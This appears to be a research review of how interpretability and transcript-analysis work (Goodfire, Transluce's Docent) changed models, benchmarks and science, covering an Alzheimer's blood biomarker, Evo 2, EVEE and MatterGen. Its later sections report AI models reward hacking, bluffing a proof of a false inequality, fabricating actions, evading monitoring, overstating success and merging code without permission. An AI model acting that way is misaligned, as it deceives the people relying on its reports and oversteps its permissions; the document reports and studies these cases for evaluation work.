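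Goodfire also compressed the activations into three dimensions and found that the fragments lay along a smooth U-shaped curve in order of length. It took changes in the curve's bend as a clue to which lengths Pleiades represents most precisely. The post's results section puts a minimum of curvature at 167 letters, but its discussion puts a peak there. A journal's reviewers would probably have caught this contradiction, but it does little harm to the rest of the work because biologists already knew that 147 and 167 were significant lengths.

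### A test that doesn't need the model

The two teams then tried to predict Alzheimer's from fragment lengths alone, without Pleiades. For each person, they calculated seven measures of length, such as the median and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions, which gave 2,478 candidate measures. They replaced each value with its rank among the 354 regions in the same person, which removes some effects of how a laboratory handled the blood. If slow processing made fragments longer by the same amount in every region, the ranks wouldn't change, but an effect that varied between regions could still alter them.

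With 2,478 measures and only 81 people, many measures will appear to predict the disease by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, about 124 would do so even if length had nothing to do with Alzheimer's. The researchers drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people, repeated the selection on each, and kept the 11 measures chosen at least 90 times. This removes measures that depend on one or two unusual patients, but it can't remove a coincidence present across the whole group, because every resample comes from the same people.

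The more important test therefore used 25 other people, from the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing (OPTIMA). They differed from the first group mainly in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. Goodfire calls this cohort independent, which is fair in that the patients are different people, but both groups come from Oxford.

The measure of success was AUROC, which has a simple meaning:

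AUROC = probability that a random patient gets a higher score than a random control

Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. If OPTIMA had 12 patients and 13 controls, there would be 156 patient-control pairs, and the length classifier's 0.78 would mean that it ranked about 122 of them correctly. For comparison, the researchers put two kinds of marker from earlier Alzheimer's research through the same selection process: methylation and an estimate of how much DNA each cell type had released.

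| Information used | AUROC on OPTIMA | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The length classifier probably does better than chance, since its whole interval lies above 0.5, but a classifier that performed at the bottom of that interval would be useless in a clinic. Goodfire's claim that length "generalizes better" than the older markers is plausible but not yet established. The intervals for length and methylation overlap from 0.56 to 0.79. Because both classifiers scored the same 25 people, a test comparing them directly could be more conclusive than the overlap suggests, but Goodfire gives only the separate intervals. The gain from adding methylation to length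 is even smaller than the difference between the two classifiers, and a few patients could account for it.

Goodfire also ran the final classifier on a Parkinson's dataset, where it scored 0.51. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the classifier detects Alzheimer's specifically and could help doctors tell the two diseases apart. But a classifier that failed on any unfamiliar dataset would get the same score. To find out which explanation is right, the researchers would need to include Alzheimer's and Parkinson's patients in one study, with one laboratory handling all the blood samples.

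Even a robust result would not establish the cause. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect the disease itself or something about how the studies collected their data. For example, if patients' blood tended to sit in the tube longer than controls' blood, white cells could burst and add long pieces of DNA to the sample. The OPTIMA test makes this kind of explanation less likely, unless the same collection problem affected both studies.

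### Whether anyone needed to look inside

Goodfire describes fragment length as a "novel class" of biomarker for Alzheimer's, though it is already well known in cancer research. Cristiano and colleagues published a genome-wide study of DNA fragmentation in cancer patients in *Nature* in 2019, which Goodfire cites, and blood tests for cancer now routinely use fragment size. *Computational Methods and Challenges in Cell-Free DNA Analysis for Multi-Cancer Early Detection* (2026) describes classifiers for oesophageal and kidney cancer that use the distribution of fragment sizes as one of their standard inputs. Goodfire claims only that nobody had systematically applied the idea to Alzheimer's, and it cites two reviews of the field as support. This modest claim is plausible, although reviews can miss small studies.

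Ordinary analysis could almost certainly have found the same signal. The final classifier is a logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, on numbers that any sequencing laboratory can calculate. A researcher who had worked on cancer blood tests might have run the usual fragment measures on the 81 samples in the first week. The teams used resampling rather than interpretability to select 11 of the 2,478 measures, and they chose the seven kinds of measure partly on the basis of earlier studies of short fragments in disease.

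Prima Mente could also have tested what its classifier relied on without a sparse autoencoder. It could have scrambled each fragment's sequence and methylation, kept its length the same, and checked whether the predictions changed. Someone would have had to suspect length first, but a DNA fragment has few obvious properties (sequence, methylation, place in the genome and length), so an analyst could test each one in turn.

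Interpretability changed the order in which two groups of specialists investigated their hypotheses. They expected methylation to matter most, but after studying the model they moved fragment length to the top of the list. Goodfire aptly calls this "hypothesis triage". Nobody outside Prima Mente can tell how much time it saved the company. It saved a lot if the team would otherwise have spent a year on methylation, and very little if someone was about to try fragment length anyway.

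The finding could also make a blood test simpler, because a test based only on fragment length could skip bisulfite treatment, a common chemical step for reading methylation. *Computational Methods and Challenges in Cell-Free DNA Analysis for Multi-Cancer Early Detection* cites a report that this treatment degrades 84–96% of the DNA. Doctors would still want to know what fragment length adds to a blood test for the protein p-tau217, and Goodfire's analysis doesn't combine the two. According to the Alzheimer's Society's *UK trial launches to transform Alzheimer's diagnosis with simple blood test*, researchers have already validated a p-tau217 test, set it up in an NHS laboratory and begun a clinical trial.

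### What Prima Mente did next

The only direct response on record is further testing. The research post mentions work in larger cohorts, and according to the customer story, the biomarkers are "currently undergoing experimental validation" and a publication will follow. No results from this testing, and no outside attempts to repeat the work, seem to have been published so far. If Prima Mente is spending laboratory time on fragment length because of the finding, it has acted on the finding, but a shift in research priorities does not amount to a documented change.

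Prima Mente's large clinical study, SANDBOX, was already planned when Goodfire published the finding, so it was not a consequence of it. The study is enrolling 1,000 patients to see whether blood tests, genetic tests, online memory tests and AI can speed up the diagnosis of dementia in the NHS. The Health Research Authority's *Project SANDBOX* records an ethics committee's opinion on 26 March 2025, ten months before Goodfire's publication, and already lists p-tau217 and "epigenetic markers" among the tests. MediWales' *Groundbreaking research study into earlier diagnosis of dementia opens in Wales* (2025) reports that the first site was opening that October. Solanki said then that the aim was to make sure "our models are safe and scalable".

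GEN reported that by February 2026, Prima Mente was using Pleiades in the SANDBOX study at 15 British sites. If Pleiades relies on fragment length, length was already influencing its results there, regardless of Goodfire's analysis. The study's descriptions for patients don't mention fragment length. Surrey and Borders Partnership's *SANDBOX* lists a blood sample for biomarker and genetic testing, online memory and thinking tasks, and a short speech test. The study is still expanding. NHS Lothian's *SANDBOX* gives a September 2026 start date for an Edinburgh site that was still being set up.

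SANDBOX would nevertheless be a good place to test the finding. With 1,000 patients instead of 25, the margin of error on the AUROC could shrink from about 0.20 to about 0.03. The patients are also suitable because they come from memory clinic waiting lists and all have symptoms that need explaining. A clinic would need the test to tell Alzheimer's apart from other causes of memory loss, which is likely to be harder than telling patients from controls.

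Prima Mente has also been building a new generation of models. Nebius, which supplies its computing, describes in *Scaling Pleiades* a pool of more than 60 trillion tokens, a 10-billion-parameter model for testing designs, and plans to go beyond 100 billion parameters. Nebius gives more data and more layers of biology, such as proteins, as the reasons. Goodfire says in its customer story that its work provided "insights for improving the model's design", but names none of them, and Nebius doesn't mention fragment length. To use the finding, a developer might give the classifier the lengths directly, or cut all fragments to one size so that the model had to learn more from methylation. Prima Mente may have done either privately.

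Prima Mente's other public news also suggests a focus on other work. The abstract of a 2026 paper on Pleiades, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, doesn't mention the finding. In March 2026 the company won $1 million for PARTHENON, a "virtual wet lab" in which researchers experiment on simulated cells (AD Data Initiative, *Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative Doubles $1M Prize Competition for Agentic AI Solutions*, 2026). The UK government gave it access to public supercomputers that spring. There is no public sign of a diagnostic product based on fragment length or of an application to a regulator. Ten months would be very fast for either, so we can infer little from their absence about whether the finding will hold up.

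GEN's article presents fragment patterns as a new class of biomarker for Alzheimer's, so the result is now part of the press coverage of Pleiades. The article credits the discovery to the model and doesn't mention Goodfire.

### Customer or research partner

It isn't clear whether Prima Mente paid Goodfire. Goodfire lists the work under customer stories and names its Ember platform as the service provided, but the same story says Prima Mente "partnered" with Goodfire, and the research post calls the work a collaboration. Neither account gives a price or mentions a contract. Goodfire had reason to do the work cheaply or for free, because it got access to an unusual model and a result to show investors, while Prima Mente got several specialists for a problem it couldn't solve alone. The companies may also have agreed to share the rights to any resulting test, which would make Goodfire's payment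 depend on the larger study.

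## What have genomics, protein and materials groups done with findings about their models?

These groups have mostly published the findings. The Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and the materials company Radical AI have each worked with Goodfire to study the internals of a scientific model, a large model trained on data such as DNA or crystal structures. The work with Arc and Mayo also produced free public tools. None of the three partners appears to have reported retraining a model, reclassifying a genetic variant or making a new material because of the findings.

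### Why scientific models are a separate market

A laboratory that uses a scientific model, unlike a company that rents a chatbot, has usually trained the model or downloaded an open-weight one, so an outside firm can examine the whole model.

For scientific customers, a finding can be valuable even if the model never changes. A drug company that learns from its model which stretch of DNA matters in a disease can run an experiment or file a patent, whereas a bank that learns something about its chatbot gains only if it then improves the chatbot. Goodfire's *Customer Stories* gives scientific discovery as one of the two main uses of its platform, alongside designing and monitoring models. An experiment, diagnosis or material that would not otherwise exist would show that these customers had acted on a finding just as well as a change to a model, dataset or deployment would. Prima Mente's laboratory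 tests of fragment length come closest to this so far.

Findings about scientific models are easier to check than findings about chatbots, even though the models themselves are harder to question. Nobody can ask a DNA model in English why it made a prediction, and few people can judge a page of its output by eye. But biologists have spent decades labelling genomes, so a researcher who thinks a feature in the model marks genes can compare it with a database, which isn't possible for a chatbot feature that seems to mark flattery.

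### Known biology inside Evo 2

Arc trained its DNA model, Evo 2, on sequences from every domain of life, using 9.3 trillion letters for the larger of its two versions. The model learned to predict the next letter, without labels showing where genes begin or what they do. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues looked for biological concepts it had learned without those labels. Seven of the paper's authors are from Goodfire, which trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 26 of 32 in the smaller version.

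Researchers usually label a feature by looking at whatever activates it. This team started from the biology instead, an approach that Mukherjee calls "concept-first" in a blog post explaining the method. It has three steps:

1. Collect stretches of DNA that contain a known element, such as a gene for transfer RNA, and others that don't.
2. Find the features that are much more active in the first group.
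3. Check the best candidates on other DNA.

The last step is the important one because the autoencoder has more than 28,000 features, so some will match almost any element by chance.

| What the feature responds to | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|
| Genes, RNA genes and the gaps between genes | Existing labels on the genome of the bacterium *E. coli* |
| Helices and sheets, two common shapes in proteins | Protein structures predicted by AlphaFold 3 |
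| Mutations that garble or cut short the rest of a gene | Mutations inserted into thousands of human genes |
| Where the coding parts of human genes start and end | The genome of the woolly mammoth |
| Viral DNA embedded in bacterial genomes | Existing labels, and scrambled sequences |

The test on mammoth DNA is the most convincing of these checks. Arc had not included mammoth DNA in the training data, and the researchers had picked the features using human DNA, so neither the training nor the choice of features could have been fitted to it. But elephant DNA may well have been in the training data, which would have made the task easier.

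The feature for viral DNA, number 19746, has the most obvious practical use. Some viruses insert their DNA into the genome of the bacterium they infect, and the inserted piece is called a prophage. Microbiologists want to find prophages because prophages can carry genes between bacteria, including genes for antibiotic resistance. The feature was active on known prophages in *E. coli* and on CRISPR spacers, which are short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections.

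When the researchers scrambled the spacers, the feature stayed active. They concluded that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses in general and has not simply memorised viral sequences. That is reasonable, but a scrambled spacer doesn't come from any virus, so the feature may partly be responding to the repeats that surround spacers. Anyone using the feature to find prophages would have to discard its hits on spacers.

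### An outside test of the virus feature

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested feature 19746 on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. The researchers, from institutions including the US National Library of Medicine, had no part in building Evo 2. They scored the feature with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

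| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| geNomad, a conventional tool | About 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| ProkBERT-mini, a DNA model with 110 million parameters | 0.658 |
| Feature 19746 from the sparse autoencoder | 0.636 |

The feature picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its score of 0.636 is still respectable because, unlike the classifiers, it wasn't trained on labelled examples. A microbiologist searching a genome would nevertheless use geNomad, and one who wanted to use Evo 2 would do slightly better with a plain classifier. As with the detectors for personal data, the autoencoder found something real, but a simpler method finds it at least as well.

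### The evolutionary tree

Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) examined the broader question of whether the model's activations reflect how closely two species are related. Related species have similar genes, and similar DNA would produce similar activations regardless of what the model had learned. Goodfire therefore sampled random regions separately for each of more than 2,400 bacterial species, covering about 5% of each genome. It ran 4,000 letters at a time through Evo 2 and averaged the activations over the last 2,000, so that the model already had the first 2,000 as context.

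Goodfire compared these averages with a standard evolutionary tree, which measures the distance between two species by the mutations in 120 genes. It found ten combinations of activations that reproduced the distances with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was about 0.9 for whole branches of the tree that Goodfire had left out of the fitting, which is the better guide to how the method would do on unfamiliar bacteria.

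*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the work in four and a half days on a single graphics processor. The same pattern appeared, but the correlations were much weaker.

| Compared with distance on the tree | Goodfire | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Direct similarity of two species' activations | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Shortest path through similar species | 0.78 | 0.379 |
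| Ten learned combinations of activations | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The replication took its species from three blocks of Arc's training data, which may have covered the tree unevenly. Its write-up also mentions five samples per species. Five 4,000-letter regions cover only 0.5% of a typical four-million-letter bacterial genome, so the replication's averages may have been much noisier than Goodfire's. Goodfire's 0.98 and the replication's 0.504 are both training figures. The gap therefore can't come from Goodfire testing on held-out branches, which is the reason the write-up suggests for not comparing the two figures. The replication supports the claim that the pattern exists but leaves its strength in doubt.

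Even the strongest version of the result may depend little on deep biological knowledge. Goodfire found that it could predict the ten combinations from how often each genome uses particular sequences of up to four letters, with a correlation of about 0.9. Biologists have known for decades that related bacteria use these sequences at similar rates. The study also used the tree as its reference for correct answers, so it could not have revealed a new relationship between species.

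### What Arc did with the findings

Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* lets anyone see where the features are active across about 100 bacterial genomes, and its *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed* is a free download of the autoencoder. That release allowed Lindsey's team to run its test. The change to Arc's public tools is documented and clearly due to the interpretability work, although the tools only display the findings.

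There is no similar evidence that the findings led to a change in Evo 2 or its data. Goodfire trained the autoencoder on the finished model. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), published when the paper appeared in *Nature*, credits Goodfire as a collaborator and announces updates made since the preprint. Goodfire would have had strong reason to advertise any update prompted by the features, but its life sciences page doesn't mention one.

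Arc's choices in the paper also suggest that it didn't depend on the features. It trained an ordinary classifier on the activations to label the coding parts of genes, with AUROC scores between 0.82 and 0.99 across eight species. To make Evo 2 write DNA with chosen properties, it generated many candidates and used separate models to select among them. Steering would have been the obvious use for the features, but Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* reported only "early signs of life" for this. Arc's visualiser page makes the stronger claim that the autoencoder can control features to generate specific DNA sequences, but the more modest account from Goodfire, the seller, is safer to rely on.

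Arc's most consequential decision about Evo 2's training data was to leave out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Arc checked the effect by testing the model's outputs, which didn't require examining its internal features. Evo 2 predicted the sequences of these viruses badly and did no better than chance when asked to write their proteins.

Interpretability work on Evo 2 has so far only validated a method by rediscovering known biology. Critics could fairly object that this doesn't change anybody's decision. The usual reply is that validation has to come first, because a feature that reliably marks known prophages is worth following when it is active in unlabelled regions. Brixi and colleagues did find feature 19746 active in regions that geNomad had not marked, some of which contained genes typical of prophages.

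Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar search using ordinary classifiers built on DNA models and found 305 unlabelled regions that at least two models had flagged. They reviewed all of them by hand and judged 22 (7%) to be likely viral DNA. That rate would be quite good for a laboratory looking for new prophages, but the search didn't need an autoencoder. The reply will be stronger when somebody experimentally confirms an element that a feature detected and the standard tools missed.

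### Scoring 4.2 million genetic variants

The Mayo Clinic work addresses a more practical problem. When doctors sequence the genome of a child with a suspected genetic disorder, they look up the child's variants (places where the DNA differs from the usual sequence) in ClinVar, a public database. Nearly half of its roughly 4.2 million variants are labeled "uncertain significance", which gives doctors little to act on.

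Goodfire and Mayo announced their collaboration in September 2025. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* presents the result, a free website called EVEE. It uses Evo 2, and works in these steps:

1. Evo 2 processes the usual sequence and the sequence with the variant, and software subtracts one set of activations from the other.
2. A probe reads the differences and scores how likely the variant is to cause disease.
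3. Other probes predict known biological elements in both sequences, such as a splice site, where the cell cuts and rejoins its RNA copy of a gene.
4. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, turns the results into a written explanation.

The first probe has an unusual way of summarising the differences. Most systems average them over all positions, which can hide a change. Suppose a variant raises activations A and B by 1 at one position and lowers both by 1 at another. Each average is zero, as if nothing had happened. EVEE's probe uses covariance, which in its simplest form is the average product of each pair:

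*C*(A, B) = average of (change in A × change in B)

In this example both products are 1, so their average is 1, and the probe can detect that A and B changed together.

The other probes produce what Goodfire calls a disruption profile. For each biological element, it compares the probe's prediction before and after the mutation:

disruption = *p*(variant) − *p*(usual sequence)

If the probe gives a 95% chance of a splice site in the usual sequence and 10% in the variant (invented figures), the disruption is −0.85. A geneticist would then suspect that the cell no longer cuts the RNA in the right place.

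### How accurate the scores are

The disease probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants with known effects. It scored 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, although its training included none. Goodfire reports that the probe beat existing predictors across variant types. One existing predictor, Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense, covers only mutations that swap one amino acid in a protein for another. Another, CADD, covers the whole genome but combines more than 100 kinds of information in a way that makes its scores hard to explain.

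The 0.997 figure probably overstates how well EVEE does on the variants doctors most need help with. Goodfire had to measure accuracy on variants that experts had already classified, which tend to be the clearer cases. Brixi and colleagues likewise warn that ClinVar favours well-studied variants. Many of the comparisons are also easy, since a mutation that cuts a protein in half is almost always worse than one that leaves it unchanged.

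*MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482 AUROC*, by the Goodfire researcher ching-goodfire, describes a similar probe on a protein model. Its test was harder, using only amino-acid swaps in proteins unrelated to any in the training data. The probe ranked a harmless variant above a harmful one in about 5% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for EVEE. The two systems use different models, so the gap doesn't measure how far EVEE's score would fall on a harder test, but an AUROC of 0.95 is a more sensible expectation than 0.997 for difficult variants in unfamiliar genes.

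The written explanations have weaker support. A language model graded the explanations for 154 well-understood variants and gave them an average of 3.8 out of 5. Explanations written from basic facts about the variant, without Evo 2's disruption profiles, averaged 2.8. The profiles clearly raised the grades, but a language model's grades may differ from an expert's, and the model that wrote the explanations may have seen the right answers for these well-understood variants during training. A panel of geneticists grading explanations of recently solved cases would be a better test.

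Most of EVEE's accuracy doesn't depend on learning something about a model. Arc had already trained a classifier on Evo 2's activations to find harmful variants in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, and it reached an AUROC of 0.95. The disruption profiles are closer to a finding about the model, because they indicate what kind of damage its activations reflect. Goodfire acknowledges that the profiles can only describe mechanisms biologists already know, since someone has to supply the labels for each probe.

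### Whether any patient's result changed

Neither Goodfire nor Mayo has reported that EVEE led anyone to reclassify a variant, diagnose a patient or change clinical practice. Goodfire calls the predictions hypotheses that need experiments and expert review. That caution is right, and so far the website mainly gives researchers another source to consult. Before reclassifying a variant, a laboratory normally weighs several kinds of evidence, such as which relatives have the disease, so EVEE could at most contribute to the decision.

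Mayo appears to have taken part in the research. *Interpretable variant effect prediction* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues) lists 22 authors, nine of whom don't appear on Goodfire's own page and are presumably from Mayo. But Mayo also has a financial interest in the technology, according to the announcement of the collaboration, so it is not a neutral source. The announcement doesn't specify whether Mayo holds shares, expects royalties or has some other arrangement. If Mayo stands to earn money from the work, it may be closer to an investor than a customer.

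Another predictor, popEVE, shows what stronger evidence would look like, though it doesn't come from an interpretability company. According to the Broad Institute's *New AI model could speed rare disease diagnosis*, researchers applied popEVE to about 30,000 undiagnosed patients with severe developmental disorders. The analysis led to a diagnosis in about a third of cases and pointed to 123 genes that nobody had linked to such disorders. Other laboratories have since confirmed 25 of them. Mayo has its own patients and sequencing data, so it could run a similar study with EVEE and count how many diagnoses the explanations helped to reach.

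### A feedback loop for Radical AI

Radical AI uses AI models to propose new materials and a largely automated laboratory to make and test them. When the company announced its partnership with Goodfire in July 2025, its chief executive, Joseph Krause, said it was critical to understand the reasoning behind the structures an AI recommends for the lab (quoted in Goodfire's *Partnering with Radical AI to Advance Materials Science with Interpretability*). The work the two companies later published improves a model's recommendations but does not explain them.

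MatterGen, an open-weight diffusion model from Microsoft, designs crystals by starting with a random arrangement of atoms and removing the randomness in many small steps. Radical AI wanted semiconductors with a band gap of 4–6 electronvolts (eV). The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry a current, and it largely determines what a semiconductor can be used for.

A useful candidate must also be stable, unique within its batch and novel, which materials scientists abbreviate to SUN. Developers can already fine-tune MatterGen to target a band gap and then adjust how strongly they steer it toward that target. If they steer too strongly, it produces the same few crystals repeatedly.

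Goodfire's *Using Self-Correcting Search to Accelerate Materials Discovery* adds a probe that reads MatterGen's activations partway through and predicts the band gap of the finished crystal. After each step, the software compares the new prediction with the previous one. It keeps any step that brings the prediction closer to the target. It also keeps some of the steps that make it worse, because a search that only ever accepts improvements can get stuck. In the usual version of this rule,

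chance of keeping a worse step = *e*^(−Δ ÷ *T*)

where Δ is how much worse the prediction became and *T* sets the tolerance. With *T* at 0.5 eV, the software would keep 61% of steps that are worse by 0.25 eV, but only 14% of those that are worse by 1 eV.

Goodfire reports about 30% more viable candidates, or 27% in one chart caption, than the same fine-tuned MatterGen produces without the probe. That gain is relative to a low base, for which Goodfire gives two figures. In the text, 6.5% of MatterGen's candidates are SUN and have the right band gap, while in a chart caption about 10% pass every filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, the probe would therefore raise the number of viable ones from 65 to about 84, or from 100 to about 129.

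The obvious cheaper alternative to the probe is to run the ordinary model for longer. Generating 1,300 candidates instead of 1,000 should give nearly 30% more good ones. Goodfire compared the two methods at the same sampling settings but not with the same amount of computing, and every rejected step wastes some computing. But a longer ordinary run would start to repeat itself, and the probe did better on both band gap and viability at every setting Goodfire tried. The probe probably helps, but a buyer would want to know how much money it saves.

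All of these results come from software, which estimated the band gaps and checked whether each crystal should be stable. Neither company has reported making one of the crystals. Radical AI seems well placed to try, since The Cognitive Revolution's *Material Abundance* says the company's laboratory can run 100 experiments a day. A first attempt at a few dozen candidates might take days or weeks, if the equipment can handle that type of material. The companies might have tried and failed to make the crystals, or they might be keeping good ones secret, since a company would want to file a patent before announcing a valuable new semiconductor.

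There is also no public statement that Radical AI uses the probe in its daily work. Three of the post's six authors came from Radical AI, and a note indicates that at least one has since left. Latent Space's *The Self-Driving Lab*, an interview with Krause, summarises his view as "the moat in materials is the lab, not the model". If he is right, a better supply of candidates would help Radical AI but won't decide whether it succeeds, because it can already propose more crystals than it can make.

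### Other sellers, and scientists who paid nothing

Reticular and Leap Labs also sell interpretability to scientists. Reticular's tools could suit a company that designs proteins, because steering how much of a protein's surface touches water might make a drug easier to dissolve. A customer would have to make such a protein in a laboratory and measure it to show that this works, since a model can easily produce a sequence that looks right but doesn't fold.

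Leap Labs' Discovery Engine trains a model on a customer's own experimental data and then extracts the patterns the model has learned. Customers don't need to own a model, which should widen the market, but the product also has to compete with ordinary statistics. A chemist with a table of 500 experiments would need to see it find something that a standard regression or decision tree had missed.

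Some scientists have used Goodfire's work on Evo 2 without hiring anyone. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* describes an attempt to separate real large-scale changes in a genome from sequencing errors. The researchers trained their own sparse autoencoders on layer 26 of Evo 2, noting that Goodfire had used that layer, and tried 31 designs before training the final one on 40,437 variants. Goodfire's study therefore seems to have influenced how the group built its tool. The group could do this for free because Arc gives the model away.

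## What has changed because of the free tools that nonprofits build?

In the best-documented change, researchers based at Princeton University dropped an agent from their public leaderboard in 2025 after Docent, a free tool from the nonprofit Transluce, helped them discover that the agent's prompt contained examples from the test. Docent searches transcripts, the written records of what AI agents did, and doesn't look inside models. Other free tools read models' activations, including Transluce's Monitor and Decode Research's website Neuronpedia. They have users, but there seems to be no public case of a developer changing a released model because of them.

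### How Docent works

An agent can use hundreds of thousands of tokens on a single task, but most benchmarks record only whether it succeeded. The transcript shows how it went about the task. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks, with transcripts totaling 2.5 billion tokens. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take more than 100,000 hours.

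Docent has a language model read the transcripts. The user describes what to look for, such as an agent finding the answer online instead of working it out. The model marks the passages that match, which the user can then open and check.

Docent applies LLM-as-a-judge to records of behaviour. It reads transcripts of what a model wrote and did, so its findings can't be credited to interpretability. In several earlier cases, a language model reading text was the cheaper method that a probe or sparse autoencoder had to beat. Docent's successes are therefore evidence for the competing approach, even though a nonprofit known for interpretability built it.

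### An agent that had seen the test

TAU-bench Airline tests whether an agent can handle an airline's customer service. Its official code includes an agent with a few worked examples in its prompt. Kapoor and colleagues had already run this agent, at considerable cost, when they found through Docent that some of the examples were tasks from the test. They discarded the results and used a general-purpose agent for that benchmark instead.

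The evidence for this change is strong because the people who made it reported their own expensive mistake. They thank two members of Transluce for feedback on the project, but they had little to gain from embarrassing themselves to make Docent look good. The change was to a leaderboard rather than to a model, dataset or deployment, but companies consult leaderboards when they choose what to deploy.

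It seems fair to credit Docent with the change, because the researchers would probably have published the bad results without it. A short program could have found the fault by searching the agent's prompt for the text of each test task, but somebody would first have had to suspect a leak in the benchmark's official code, and the researchers had spent their money without suspecting one. It is less clear whether TAU-bench's maintainers corrected the code. Correcting it would be the more valuable repair, because anyone who ran the official agent would have had the same problem.

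Docent also found other weaknesses. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents found the official answer on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face or in a paper. Agents on this benchmark were also told not to guess, which led Claude Opus 4.1 to withhold some answers after it had found the right information. The researchers checked a sample of Docent's flags by hand, which shows how often a flag is right but not how much Docent misses. They applied Docent to only 2,184 of 25,000 runs (Kirgis, 2025, *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*).

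### Other faulty tests

Transluce has published similar discoveries of its own. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the tool's launch announcement, includes two. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page that profiles Transluce, adds one about OpenAI's coding models.

| Test | What Docent helped to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode | GPT-4o tried to use software packages that weren't installed | With the packages added, its score rose from 68.6% to 78% |
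| A task to hack a blogging service | Claude read the secret answer in a setup file instead of carrying out the attack | With the answer removed from the file, Claude no longer solved the task |
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.1 Codex ran out of time in 49% of runs, against 29% for GPT-5 Codex | An explanation for the newer model's score, which was 6.5 points lower |

The InterCode gain of more than nine points is large enough to mislead somebody comparing two models. But Transluce repaired only its own copy of the test, much as Goodfire has often edited its own copies of models. Other users benefit only if they or InterCode's developers make the same repair.

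Transluce's explanation for Terminal-Bench is plausible. The newer model timed out in 20 more runs per 100 than the older one, and it would have closed the gap by succeeding in about a third of those extra runs. The test's instructions don't mention a time limit. Its authors could add that information, though a customer who needs fast results might prefer a score that penalises a slow model.

Evaluators can get similar results from other transcript analysis tools. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, ran agents on SWE-bench Verified, which asks them to fix past bugs in open-source software. NIST reports that CAISI used its transcript analysis tool to catch agents looking up newer versions of the software, where the bugs had already been fixed. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install what they needed, and it said it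 was updating the way it ran the test. Docent can't be credited with this correction, because CAISI used its own tool.

### What developers did with the results

Anthropic used Docent while developing Claude 4, together with Clio, its own tool for analysing large numbers of conversations. Anthropic says in the model's system card, a safety report published at release, that its review found reward hacking and some impossible tasks in the training. In one task, Claude Opus 4 had to prove a false inequality about three numbers. If all three are −1, the side that should be smaller is 18 and the other is 0. The model worked this out in its written reasoning, then submitted a plausible-looking proof without mentioning the problem.

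A developer would want to remove such tasks because they could teach a model to bluff. Anthropic may well have removed them, but its public account of the review doesn't mention any fix. Transluce's *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, an appeal to donors, makes the stronger claim that developers have used its systems "to align frontier models like Claude 4". That would be true if Anthropic acted on what it found, which seems likely.

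Anthropic does describe repairs to its own model elsewhere in the system card. Ordinary testing of the model's behaviour showed that early versions of Claude Opus 4 obeyed harmful instructions, for example by shopping for illegal drugs. Anthropic investigated and found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that covered harmful instructions of this type. It then changed the training in several ways, and reports that the final model very rarely behaved like this.

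Transluce also investigates models itself. Its researchers tested OpenAI's o3 before release and found that it persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users. In its appeal to donors, Transluce cites press coverage and says the report got more views on social media than OpenAI's announcement of the model. It doesn't mention any change to o3, although a change would have made a stronger case for funding.

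Transluce's later investigation, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained severe cases of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained severe cases of misrepresenting success. Some agents merged code without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. These figures help buyers estimate how many flags would be correct from a monitor like the one Goodfire offers through Baseten. At that monitor's reported accuracy, about 18% of flags would be correct if 1 session in 50 were bad, compared with 1% if 1 in 1,000 were. The behaviours Transluce measured aren't identical to reward hacking, so 18% is only a rough guide.

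### Tools that read activations

Monitor lets users explore the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in plain English. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released the database behind it in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, with a written description of every neuron. The model has about 459,000 neurons in its MLP layers, far too many for people to label, so the researchers trained another eight-billion-parameter model to write the descriptions. These scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. A user puzzled by one of Llama's answers can search for neurons by topic, strengthen or weaken them, and see whether the answer changes.

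Transluce counts more than 12,000 downloads of its neuron descriptions. That total may include repeated automated downloads, so it doesn't show how many researchers built something with the descriptions. The descriptions also cover only one model, from 2024, so a company that uses a different model can't apply them to its product.

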